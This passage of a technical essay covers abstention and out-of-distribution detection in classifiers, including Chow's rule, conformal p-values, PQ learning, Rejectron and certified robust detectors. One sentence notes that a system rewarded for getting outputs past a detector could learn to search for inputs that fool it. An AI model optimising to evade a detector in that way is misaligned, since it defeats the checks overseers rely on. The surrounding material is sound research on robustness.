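The impossibility theorems concern the worst case, in which a method must work for every pair of distributions on the list, even a pair that an opponent chose after studying the method. Most foreign inputs are not chosen this way, which may be why simple scores often detect far inputs well despite the theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that theorists study average cases instead.

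I would not dismiss the theorems on these grounds, though.

Detectors do badly on the letter K and other near inputs, even though no opponent designed these inputs. The theorems also show that any method that works must assume something about foreign inputs or the rule for validity. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

The positive theorems need as much caution. They assume a gap or a degree of smoothness that valid examples cannot confirm, and they can require an enormous number of examples. Results in the limit don't bound how many examples are needed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with a list of two sets, all strings and all strings of even length. A learner can guess "even length" until a string of odd length appears, and it will eventually be right, but even after a million strings of even length, the next could have odd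 length.

The theorem about negative examples has the same weakness, because it assumes that every invalid input eventually appears with a label. How much a few labels help depends on the list. If at most one integer is invalid, a single negative example shows that all the others are valid. For richer lists, Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples are needed.

If the negative examples are random draws from one foreign distribution, and the family of rules has a finite VC dimension, ordinary learning theory gives a numerical guarantee. But the guarantee covers only that distribution, so it would not cover the hamsters and mice that Li and colleagues showed to a network whose only negative examples were cups and skyscrapers. Unlabelled inputs collected while the filter is in use can provide some of the missing information, since they come from the distribution it has to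 handle.

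## Deciding when to abstain, and what can be guaranteed

Turning a detector score into a decision requires a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with abstaining. C. K. Chow studied this choice in 1957 for machines that read characters, and his rule is still the usual starting point.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs $c$. If $p_k$ is the true probability that class $k$ is correct, answering $k$ has an expected cost of $1 - p_k$. The cheapest answer is the most probable class, and abstaining is cheaper still if

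$$c < 1 - \max_k p_k, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \max_k p_k < 1 - c.$$

With $c = 0.1$, the model should abstain when its top probability is below 0.9, which is the threshold Vendrov suggested for confusing digits. If a digit has a 95% chance of being a 7, answering "7" has an expected loss of 0.05 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1, so the model should answer. If a scrawl is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, either answer has an expected loss of 0.5, so the model should abstain.

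The rule does not need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with two classes and $c = 0.2$, it makes no difference whether the top probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

Chow's rule also gives the right result for a chicken if it uses the true probability that any digit is correct. That probability is zero, so the model should abstain whenever the penalty for abstaining is smaller than the penalty for a mistake. But the network's estimate is 99.9%. If $v$ is the probability that the input is valid, and $q$ is the top class probability assuming that it is, the best answer is right with probability $vq$. The model should therefore abstain when $vq < 1 - c$. An apparent 7 with $q = 0.99$ but $v = 0.8$ has a 79% chance of being right, so at $c = 0.1$ the model should abstain. The rule is simple to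 apply if we know $v$, but $v$ is hard to estimate with the detectors.

### Calibration and coverage

Even for valid inputs, the true class probabilities are hard to estimate with deep networks, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes. The usual correction, *temperature scaling*, divides every logit by a number $T$ before applying softmax. Developers choose the $T$ that minimizes cross-entropy loss on labelled inputs held out from training. For the logits (6, 2, 0), raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the top probability from 98% to 84% without changing the top class.

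A calibrated network may still be bad at choosing when to abstain. If it classifies 97% of digits correctly and gives every digit 97% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the 3% it gets wrong. The *risk-coverage curve* measures how well a model chooses when to abstain. It plots risk, the error rate among the inputs the model answers, against coverage, the share of inputs it answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed this trade-off in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv later applied the analysis to deep networks.

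The table gives an invented example with 1,000 digits. The last column adds 100 coats, of which 63 get more than 99% confidence, much as in Dupont's test, and 80 get more than 90%.

| Confidence required | Digits answered | Digits misread | Coverage | Risk | Risk with 100 coats added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 99% | 800 | 4 | 80% | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Above 90% | 900 | 10 | 90% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
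| None | 1,000 | 30 | 100% | 3.0% | 11.8% |

On digits alone, a threshold of 99% cuts the risk to a sixth of its level without a threshold. When the coats are included, the same threshold gives a risk of 7.8%, and no threshold in the table brings it near 0.5%.

Calibration on digits cannot prevent this, because two networks that give the same outputs on every digit are equally well calibrated, even if one assigns a coat 10% for each class and the other assigns it 99% for one class. Calibration can also fail on valid inputs that look unfamiliar. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) cites a large comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that uncertainty estimates from every method got worse as inputs shifted further from the training data.

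### A bound on false refusals

*Conformal p-values* give a guarantee without requiring accurate probabilities. We set aside $n$ valid inputs that played no part in training and compute their detector scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, where a low score means a strange input. The p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s(x)\}}{n + 1}.$$

Suppose there are 99 calibration scores. If the new score is lower than all of them, the p-value is $1/100 = 0.01$. If five of them are at least as low as the new score, the p-value is $6/100 = 0.06$.

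If the new input comes from the same distribution as the 99 calibration inputs, each of the 100 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so a valid input has at most a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01. By the same reasoning, a model that refuses inputs with p-values of 0.05 or less will refuse at most 5% of valid inputs.

The guarantee limits how often the model refuses valid inputs, but not how often it accepts nonsense, because this argument works for any score, even a useless one. With a random number as the score, the model would still refuse only 5% of valid inputs, but it would also refuse only 5% of nonsense. SCALE, the detector that worked well on ResNet-50, accepted 98% of far pictures on Swin-B at a threshold that accepted 95% of valid ones. A conformal threshold would limit its false refusals to 5% and still admit about 98% of those pictures.

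The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration scores, the actual rate of false refusals has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so an unlucky set could produce a rate of 9%. With 9,999 scores, the standard deviation falls to about 0.2 points. The guarantee covers only valid inputs from the calibration distribution, so if all the calibration digits were written in ink, the model could refuse every 7 written in chalk without violating it.

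The shared calibration set causes another problem when many inputs are tested together. If its lowest scores happen to be unusually high, every new input gets a p-value that is too small. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that the resulting dependence between p-values invalidates Fisher's combination test, a standard way to combine them, for testing whether a batch contains any outliers.

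### When nonsense is rare

Most refusals can be false even when a detector refuses only 5% of valid inputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are nonsensical and the detector catches 40% of them. It would then refuse 40 nonsensical inputs and 495 valid ones.

| | Refused | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Nonsensical | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

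Only 40 of the 535 refusals, or 7.5%, are correct. The detector lowers the share of nonsense among accepted inputs from 1% to 0.6%, but it also refuses 495 valid inputs. If half of the inputs were nonsensical, the same detector would refuse 250 valid inputs and 2,000 nonsensical ones, so 89% of its refusals would be correct.

Chow's costs show whether the detector is worth using. If the classifier labels every valid input correctly, answering the 535 refused inputs would produce 40 mistakes, at a cost of 40, while refusing them costs $535c$. The detector therefore lowers the total cost only if $c$ is below $40/535$, or about 0.075. At $c = 0.1$, the total cost is 113.5 with the detector and 100 without it.

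One could instead control the share of refusals that are false. The expected value of this share is called the *false discovery rate*, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes as a natural measure of error when testing many inputs at once. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a chosen level $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $qi/m$, and refuses the inputs with the $i$ smallest p-values. "Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values" proves that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate when all the p-values are computed from the same calibration set.

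This procedure needs many calibration scores, though. Suppose we want at most 10% of refusals to be false among the 10,000 inputs. With 99 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 0.01, so the procedure refuses either nothing or at least 1,000 inputs. For it to refuse just 40 inputs, their p-values must be at most $0.1 \times 40/10{,}000 = 0.0004$. That takes at least 2,499 calibration scores, all higher than the scores of the 40 inputs. The guarantee doesn't limit missed nonsense either, because a procedure that refuses nothing has a false discovery rate of zero.

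### Using the inputs that arrive

To limit how often the model answers nonsensical inputs, we need some information about the inputs it will receive. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the learner a set of unlabeled test inputs. This suits a system that processes inputs in batches or reviews a day's inputs afterwards.

In their model, training inputs come from a distribution $P$ and test inputs from a distribution $Q$, which can be anything. The same unknown rule $f$ determines the correct label of every input, and $f$ belongs to a known family of rules with VC dimension $d$. The learner outputs a classifier $h$ and a region $S$ of inputs to accept. It *PQ-learns* the family if, with high probability,

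$$P(x \notin S) + Q(x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)) \le \epsilon.$$

The first term is the rate of refusals on training-like inputs, and the second is the rate of wrong answers on test inputs. A limit on refusals of test inputs would be unreasonable, because the learner may have to refuse them all if they are all unlike the training inputs. But the refusal rate on test inputs is at most the refusal rate on training-like inputs plus the *total variation distance* between $P$ and $Q$. If 90% of test inputs come from $P$ and the rest are unlike anything in it, this distance is 0.1.

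Every input has a correct label under $f$, so the model seems to cover the chalk 7 but not the chicken. It does cover the chicken if the labels are "valid" and "nonsensical" and all the training examples are valid. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that training sets with only one label are useful for detecting anomalies.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Train a classifier $h$ that gets every training example right.
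2. Among the rules in the family that also get every training example right, find the rule $c$ that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs still accepted.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, refuse every input on which $h$ and $c$ disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with $h$.

Step 2 can use an ordinary training procedure on an artificial dataset. This dataset contains $n + 1$ copies of each training example, labeled by $h$, and one copy of each of the $n$ test inputs, with the opposite of $h$'s label. Misclassifying one training example therefore adds more errors than misclassifying all the test inputs, so the classifier with the fewest errors matches $h$ on the training examples and contradicts it on as many test inputs as possible.

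Rejectron solves a problem that is impossible with valid examples alone. Suppose valid inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the only nonsensical input is some number $x$. The learner has 1,000 valid examples and 1,000 test inputs, and 100 of the test inputs are $x$. It starts with the rule "everything is valid". The rule "everything except $x$ is valid" fits the training examples equally well but disagrees with the first rule on 10% of test inputs. This is more than $\epsilon = 0.05$, so Rejectron refuses $x$. The remaining test inputs are all different, so no other rule that excludes a single number disagrees on more than one of them, and the algorithm stops. If $x$ had appeared only once, Rejectron would have accepted it and made one error in 1,000 test inputs.

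The limit on errors follows from the stopping condition. The true rule $f$ fits the training data, so it was one of the candidates in step 2. If the accepted inputs that $h$ gets wrong made up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the whole test set, Rejectron could have chosen $f$ and continued. The limit on refusals depends on two facts. Rejectron never refuses a training example, because $h$ and every $c$ agree on all of them. It also runs for fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds, because each round removes more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set. With so few rules defining it, the refused region is unlikely to contain much of $P$ without containing a training example.

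With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the refusal rate on $P$ is at most $\epsilon^*$ and the error rate on $Q$ is at most $2\epsilon^*$, where

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a family with $d = 2$, such as intervals on a line, 100,000 examples of each kind limit refusals to 4.5% and errors to 8.9%, with 95% probability. For $d = 10{,}000$, reducing $\epsilon^*$ to 5% takes about 670 million examples of each kind. Halving the bound takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning.

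### Why test inputs are necessary

Suppose there are 8,000 possible inputs, all equally common in training. One has the label 1 and the rest have the label 0. After 1,000 training examples, at least 7,000 inputs remain unseen, probably including the one labelled 1. A learner that must choose now which inputs to answer can refuse all the unseen ones, but it then refuses at least seven-eighths of $P$. If it labels most of them 0 instead, it probably mislabels the input labelled 1. An adversary can then send only that input, making the error rate 100%.

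Seeing the test inputs helps because the repetition is visible, but a small test set helps only a little. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with $m$ test inputs and $n$ training examples, no learner can always keep the expected sum of refusals and errors below a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\min(m, n)}}.$$

For $d = 1$ and $m = 10{,}000$, their adversary starts with 10,000 genuine test inputs and picks 100 different ones that are labelled 0 and did not appear in training. It adds the hidden input labelled 1 and repeats each of the 101 inputs 99 times. The learner cannot tell which of them is labelled 1. If it refuses them all, it refuses 100 of the 10,000 genuine inputs, or 1%. If it labels them all 0, it gets 99 of the 10,000 altered test inputs wrong, also about 1%. Labelling them all 1 is far worse. With only 100 test inputs, the figure is about 10%.

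Goldwasser and colleagues also tested the repetition attack on classifiers of eight lower-case letters. They found one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel slightly each time. They then mixed the copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network by Geifman and El-Yaniv that learns when to abstain without seeing test inputs, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% in the attack. (The second figure is too high for a set that is half ordinary letters, so it probably covers only the copies.) A simplified version of unsupervised Rejectron trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and refuses those that clearly look like test inputs. At a suitable threshold, it had a low error rate and refused few ordinary letters.

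On a more natural shift, where half of the test inputs were capital letters, SelectiveNet refused mostly capitals and had an error rate of 0.8%. So methods without test inputs can work on some shifts despite the theorem, but they have no guarantee, and an adversary can exploit a single mistake.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, combine this approach with Chow's costs. Their algorithm considers every rule in the family that fits the training data, and chooses its refusals to minimise the cost under the worst of those rules. The expected cost per test input is at most

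$$c\,\lVert P - Q\rVert_{TV} + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

where the first factor after $c$ is the total variation distance. If 10% of test inputs are foreign, $c = 0.1$, $d = 2$ and $n = 100{,}000$, this is about 0.0107. Refusing exactly the foreign inputs would already cost 0.01, so not knowing which inputs are foreign adds very little. The bound is much better than Rejectron's because it counts the total cost on test inputs and does not separately limit refusals on $P$.

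### Rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron depends on finding the best classifier in a family, which is computationally intractable even for some simple families. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) makes the problem easier by letting the learner reject a whole test set. If the learner accepts the set, its classifier must have a low error rate on the test distribution (*soundness*). If the test distribution equals the training distribution, the learner must accept with high probability (*completeness*).

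One of their algorithms compares averages in the test set with those expected from the training distribution. Suppose the training inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so the average square of each coordinate is 1. If a coordinate's average square in the test set is 1.5, the algorithm rejects the set. It also compares the averages of products of several coordinates. If all the averages match closely enough, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier.

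This may not help someone with 100 nonsensical inputs among 10,000. Completeness doesn't require the learner to accept a test set if there is any shift, so the learner may reject all 10,000. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, point out that earlier algorithms can reject a test set over a shift much smaller than their target error rate. The paper's own algorithms tolerate moderate shifts. It also gives the first efficient PQ learners for several standard families, which work when the training inputs follow a known distribution such as the normal.

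Rejecting a whole set is more useful as an alarm that a model needs retraining. Ginsberg and colleagues adapted Rejectron to neural networks to build such an alarm, the Detectron. They list three practical problems with Rejectron: it handles only two classes, its copies of the training set require about $n^2$ examples, and it doesn't control overfitting. The last is the most serious, because a flexible network can memorise the training labels and still disagree with $h$ on almost any test input, valid or not. The Detectron therefore also trains networks to disagree with $h$ on fresh valid inputs, and raises the alarm only if disagreement is higher on the test set than on those inputs. It outperformed earlier tests for shift, especially with as few as ten test inputs.

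Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that, for arbitrary training distributions, an efficient method for rejecting whole sets of inputs gives an efficient method for rejecting single inputs, and vice versa, even though rejecting single inputs looks harder. If a learner rejects 1% of sets of 1,000 training inputs and 91% of sets of 1,000 test inputs, then replacing the training inputs in a set with test inputs one at a time raises the chance of rejection by 90 percentage points over 1,000 steps. At least one step must therefore raise it by 0.09 points or more. By putting a single input at that position in the set, we can judge whether it came from training very slightly better than by guessing.

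The proof combines many such weak tests to divide the input space into regions. In some regions, the whole-set learner accepts, so its classifier is reliable there. Other regions contain almost only test inputs, and the new learner abstains on those. The rest contain so few test inputs that errors there add little to the overall test error.

PQ learning is believed to be intractable for half-planes and their higher-dimensional versions when the training distribution can be anything. If so, the equivalence means that rejecting whole test sets is intractable too. Klivans and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if, before seeing the test set, the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

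Assumptions about the training distribution also help. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) search for polynomials whose average is much larger on test inputs than on training inputs, separately among the inputs the classifier labels 0 and those it labels 1. They refuse the inputs on which such a polynomial is very large, then repeat the search. Each step removes a much larger share of the test distribution than of the training distribution. ("Chow" refers to a function's Chow parameters, not to Chow's rule.) For some families of rules on $d$ variables, the running time falls from exponential in $d$ to polynomial. But the training inputs must follow a distribution such as the normal distribution or the uniform distribution on bit strings, and photographs follow neither.

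*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to systems that take a series of actions. The learner has recordings of an expert's actions in one environment, but only the situations the expert encountered in another. It follows one policy that fits the recordings and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit them would act differently. If the total loss over a series is bounded, the number of recordings needed does not grow with the length of the series.

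### Abstention relative to a set of hypotheses

The inputs that Rejectron refuses depend on the family of rules someone chose for it. *Exactness at Inference* (September 2026) generalizes this point. It argues that an uncertainty score added to a trained network cannot work in general, because whether the training data determine an answer depends on the hypotheses under consideration.

Its example is the function $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$, with 1,200 training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and test points at distances of 2.2 to 4. A search through formulas recovered the function exactly. Since the sine repeats whenever $x^2 + y^2$ grows by $2\pi$, 56.3% of the test points have the same value as some point in the training region. The paper counts these points as answerable. On average, they were further from the training data than the other test points (1.16 against 0.82), and the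 predictions of an ensemble of networks differed more on them. A detector based on distance or ensemble disagreement would therefore tend to reject the answerable points first.

This is a good counterexample to the idea that distant inputs have no answer, but the 56.3% also depends on the hypotheses. Someone who knows only that the function repeats every $2\pi$ can answer only those points. Someone who accepts the formula can also answer the other 43.7%. Someone who assumes only that the function is continuous cannot be certain of any, because the training region covers just 0.61 of a period, so the data never show the function repeating. All three have the same data, which supports the principle but makes the percentage less meaningful.

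The hypotheses can also be wrong. In the paper's test with sine removed from the available operations, the search returned a wrong formula that still beat its nearest rival by a clear margin. The warning sign was a poor fit to the training data, but even this may be missing with a flexible network, which can fit the training data closely and still be wrong elsewhere. The PQ guarantees weaken too. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best rule in the family is wrong on up to 1% of inputs, no learner can guarantee that refusals and errors together stay below about 3.5%.

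The principle is too strong as a general claim about abstention. Conformal p-values limit false refusals without any hypotheses about which inputs are nonsensical, and we need such hypotheses only to limit how often the model answers nonsensical inputs.

Refusing every input whose label is undetermined would also be too cautious. Kalai and Kanade warn that this can lead to refusing the entire test set, even when there is no shift. Suppose exactly one of a million numbers is nonsensical, and it could be any of them. The validity of an unseen number is undetermined until the exception turns up, but a learner that accepts them all is wrong about only one. Chow's rule would accept them unless the penalty for abstaining were almost zero. "Exactness at Inference" similarly acknowledges that a system that abstains whenever it lacks a premise also abstains where interpolation would have worked.

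Agreement between hypotheses also doesn't show that an input is valid. If every digit classifier in a family labels a picture of a chicken as a 5, the family determines the answer, but the answer is still wrong. For the system to refuse the picture, the family has to include rules about which pictures are digits, and someone has to choose those rules.

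## Inputs designed to be accepted

Rejectron's guarantee holds even when an adversary picks the test inputs, because the learner receives those inputs before choosing which to refuse. Most detectors fix their rule before the inputs arrive, so anyone can search for the rule's mistakes. Suppose a detector accepts one in 1,000 nonsensical inputs. Someone who tries 5,000 unrelated ones has a 99% chance of getting at least one accepted.

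Random trial is also a slow way to search. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on this weakness, explains that the calculation used to adjust a network's weights during training can also be used to adjust a picture's pixels. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, measured the effect. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure separated random noise from valid pictures with an AUROC of 0.99. When they searched a region around each noise image for the point with the highest confidence, the AUROC fell to 0.00.

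The search can happen without a hostile person. The algorithm that evolved fooling images kept whatever scored higher, and any system rewarded for getting its outputs past a detector could end up doing the same. The essay illustrates the danger with an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, in which the two classes were points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, a network made no errors on 10 million new ones. But its boundary between the spheres was wrong along most of its axes, so it misclassified some points on them. A directed search could find these points, even though random sampling almost never would.

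### Low confidence far from the data

A guarantee has to cover every input in some region, including those nobody has tried. Meinke and Hein obtain one by combining a classifier with two density models, one for valid inputs and one for outliers. With $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(k \mid x, \text{valid})\,p(x \mid \text{valid}) + \frac{1}{K}\,\lambda\, p(x \mid \text{foreign})}{p(x \mid \text{valid}) + \lambda\, p(x \mid \text{foreign})},$$

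where $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of foreign to valid inputs (1 in their experiments). If the foreign density is much higher, every class gets about $1/K$, however confident the classifier is.

Both densities are Gaussian mixtures. These model images less accurately than a flow or a VAE, but their values far from the data are easy to control. Training keeps every foreign component at least twice as wide as the widest valid one, so the valid density falls faster with distance than the foreign density.

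For example, suppose one-dimensional valid inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs follow one with the same centre and standard deviation 2. With ten classes and a classifier that is always certain, the combined confidence is 70% at the centre, 38% at a distance of 2 and 10.4% at a distance of 4. The ReLU theorem still applies to the classifier, but far from the centre the classifier's certainty barely affects the combined confidence.

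The same densities also bound confidence throughout a ball around a noise image. A point within distance $R$ of the image is at most $R$ closer to any valid component, and at most $R$ further from any foreign one, than the image itself is, which limits the ratio of the densities. If the foreign density is at least 89 times the valid density throughout the ball, confidence cannot exceed 11%. Meinke and Hein found the largest such ball around each of 200 noise images, and these were the regions in which their search defeated outlier exposure. The combined model's error rate was 5.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary classifier, and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.3%.

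Noise is the easiest kind of input to certify. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) tested the model on photographs from other datasets, allowing each pixel to change slightly. The model gave no useful guarantees for these photographs, and a search for harmful pixel changes lowered its AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.93 to 0.23.

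### Certifying a ball around each outlier

Bitterwolf and colleagues instead bound what the network can output. They let every pixel change by up to $\epsilon$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and then compute the highest confidence any such change could produce.

1. Replace each pixel by an interval. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a pixel of 0.5 becomes the interval from 0.49 to 0.51.
2. Find the smallest and largest total that each hidden unit could receive. If a unit computes $2a - 3b + 0.5$, with $a$ between 0.49 and 0.51 and $b$ between 0.39 and 0.41, its total lies between 0.25 and 0.35.
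3. Apply the ReLU function to both ends, and repeat for each layer. At the last layer, this gives an upper bound $u_{kj}$ on the lead of class $k$'s logit over class $j$'s.
4. The probability of class $k$ is then at most $1/\sum_j e^{-u_{kj}}$, where $u_{kk} = 0$. With ten classes, if no class can lead another by more than 1, confidence is at most 23%.

The bound is always valid but can be loose, because it treats the units as if they varied independently. If two units always output the same number between 0.25 and 0.35, their difference is zero, but the intervals allow anything from −0.1 to 0.1.

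Training lowers this bound on a large collection of outliers, whereas outlier exposure lowers only the confidence at each outlier itself. The guaranteed AUROC in the table uses the upper bound on confidence for every foreign picture. The column before it uses the highest confidence a search found, so the true worst-case AUROC lies between the two.

| Valid pictures | Radius | Foreign pictures | No search | With search | Guaranteed |
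|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | Clothing | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | Letters | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

The house-number result is excellent, and none of the foreign sets appeared in training. But the model again struggles with inputs that resemble its training data. The digit classifier separates letters from digits almost perfectly, but does little better than guessing when someone searches for letters it will accept. For CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUROC of 0.423 is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, although it proves that the model beats outlier exposure, whose AUROC fell to 0.11 under such a search.

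For CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the bound only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch. Their outliers included some pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes, and applying the bound to every outlier reduced the ordinary AUROC to 0.70.

Accuracy was 96.3% on house numbers (95.5% with ordinary training), 98.7% on digits (99.4%) and 90.1% on CIFAR-10 (90.1%). This comparison makes the method look better than it should, though, because both used fairly shallow networks to keep the intervals tight. A standard ResNet gets about 95% on CIFAR-10.

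### A certified detector beside an ordinary classifier

*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) avoids this drawback by using two networks. A small network estimates the probability that an input is valid, and a standard ResNet chooses the class. Training applies interval bounds only to the small network. The combined model multiplies the ResNet's class probabilities by the small network's estimate, $p(\text{valid} \mid x)$, and shares the remaining probability equally among the classes. Outlier exposure trains a single network to approximate this same mixture.

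With two networks, bounding the small network's output is enough to bound the final confidence. If $p(\text{valid} \mid x)$ is at most 0.2 everywhere in a ball, then with ten classes the final confidence there is at most $0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.28$, even if the ResNet assigns probability 1 to one class.

The design also prevents certainty far from the data. The small network's last hidden units are never negative, and all their outgoing weights are negative. As an input moves outwards along a ray, these units normally grow, which drives the probability that the input is valid to zero.

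On CIFAR-10, the combined model was 94.99% accurate, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary ResNet. Its AUROC against house numbers was 0.98 without a search. At a radius of 0.01, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.533 and the best search lowered the measured AUROC to 0.541, so the bound was very tight. With nine ImageNet animal classes as the valid set, the guaranteed AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.68 for flowers, aircraft and cars, with no loss of accuracy. With CIFAR-100 as the valid set, the guaranteed AUROC against house numbers was only 0.20.

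These guarantees barely reduce the model's performance, but they are weak. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method they tested, including theirs, could guarantee a useful false positive rate. With a threshold that accepts 95% of valid pictures, there is still no useful guaranteed limit on how many altered foreign ones will pass.

The certificates also cover only small changes to particular foreign pictures. Someone designing an input can start from any picture and change it as much as they like. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences in general, argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

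### What a robust detector would imply

Another kind of attack slightly alters a valid picture so that the classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten proposed detectors for such pictures and found that many failed even against attacks designed without knowledge of the detector. Many researchers had expected these pictures to be easier to detect than to classify correctly.

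*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows why this should not be surprising. A classifier that can refuse is robust on a valid picture $x$ at radius $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every picture within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or refuses. Any such classifier can be turned into one that never refuses and is robust at radius $\epsilon/2$.

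1. Take an altered picture $\hat x$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, use its label, which must be right.
2. If the detector refuses, search all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use that picture's label.
3. The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it.
4. Whatever the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so its label is also right.

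Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one, by choosing the nearer message.

The new classifier is impractical because step 2 requires searching every picture in a ball, but it needs no extra training data. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can catch every wrong label within $\epsilon$ of $x$ if it refuses any input that has a differently labelled picture within $\epsilon/2$. If $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the point halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels that point correctly because it is robust at $\epsilon/2$, so if it gives $\hat x$ a wrong label, the two labels differ and it refuses $\hat x$.

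The theorem can be used to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector reportedly had 75% robust accuracy at a radius of 2.9 (in ordinary distance between pictures). This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier had only 30%. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any known. One detector was reported to work on MNIST at a radius larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks not aimed at the detector.

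An implausible implication does not disprove a claim, because the implied classifier can use unlimited computation, which might make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts that it would, because the evidence suggests that the main obstacle is a shortage of data. Certified methods fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255 per pixel, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

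The theorem is about altered images of digits and does not directly cover altered images of chickens. A model can reject a chicken without deciding between digits, which may be why certifying low confidence around outliers reduces accuracy so little. But the theorem does apply to a filter whose two classes are "valid" and "nonsensical". It implies that, with unlimited computation, letting the filter pass doubtful cases to a person can at most double the radius at which it is robust.

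### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods provide no certificates and are instead tested against strong searches for inputs that fool them. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trains a network on both valid pictures and outliers, and penalises it if a small change to either greatly alters its output. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 classifiers when each pixel may change by up to 8/255. The robust classifier was trained to resist changes to valid pictures only.

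| Training | CIFAR-100: no search | Foreign altered | Both altered | House numbers: no search | Foreign altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Robust classifier | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| HALO | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

"Both altered" means the search also makes valid pictures look foreign, which an attacker might do to cause false refusals. HALO is clearly better than the alternatives when the search alters pictures, but it is somewhat worse at detection when pictures are unaltered. On CIFAR-100, it still does no better than guessing when the search alters both sets.

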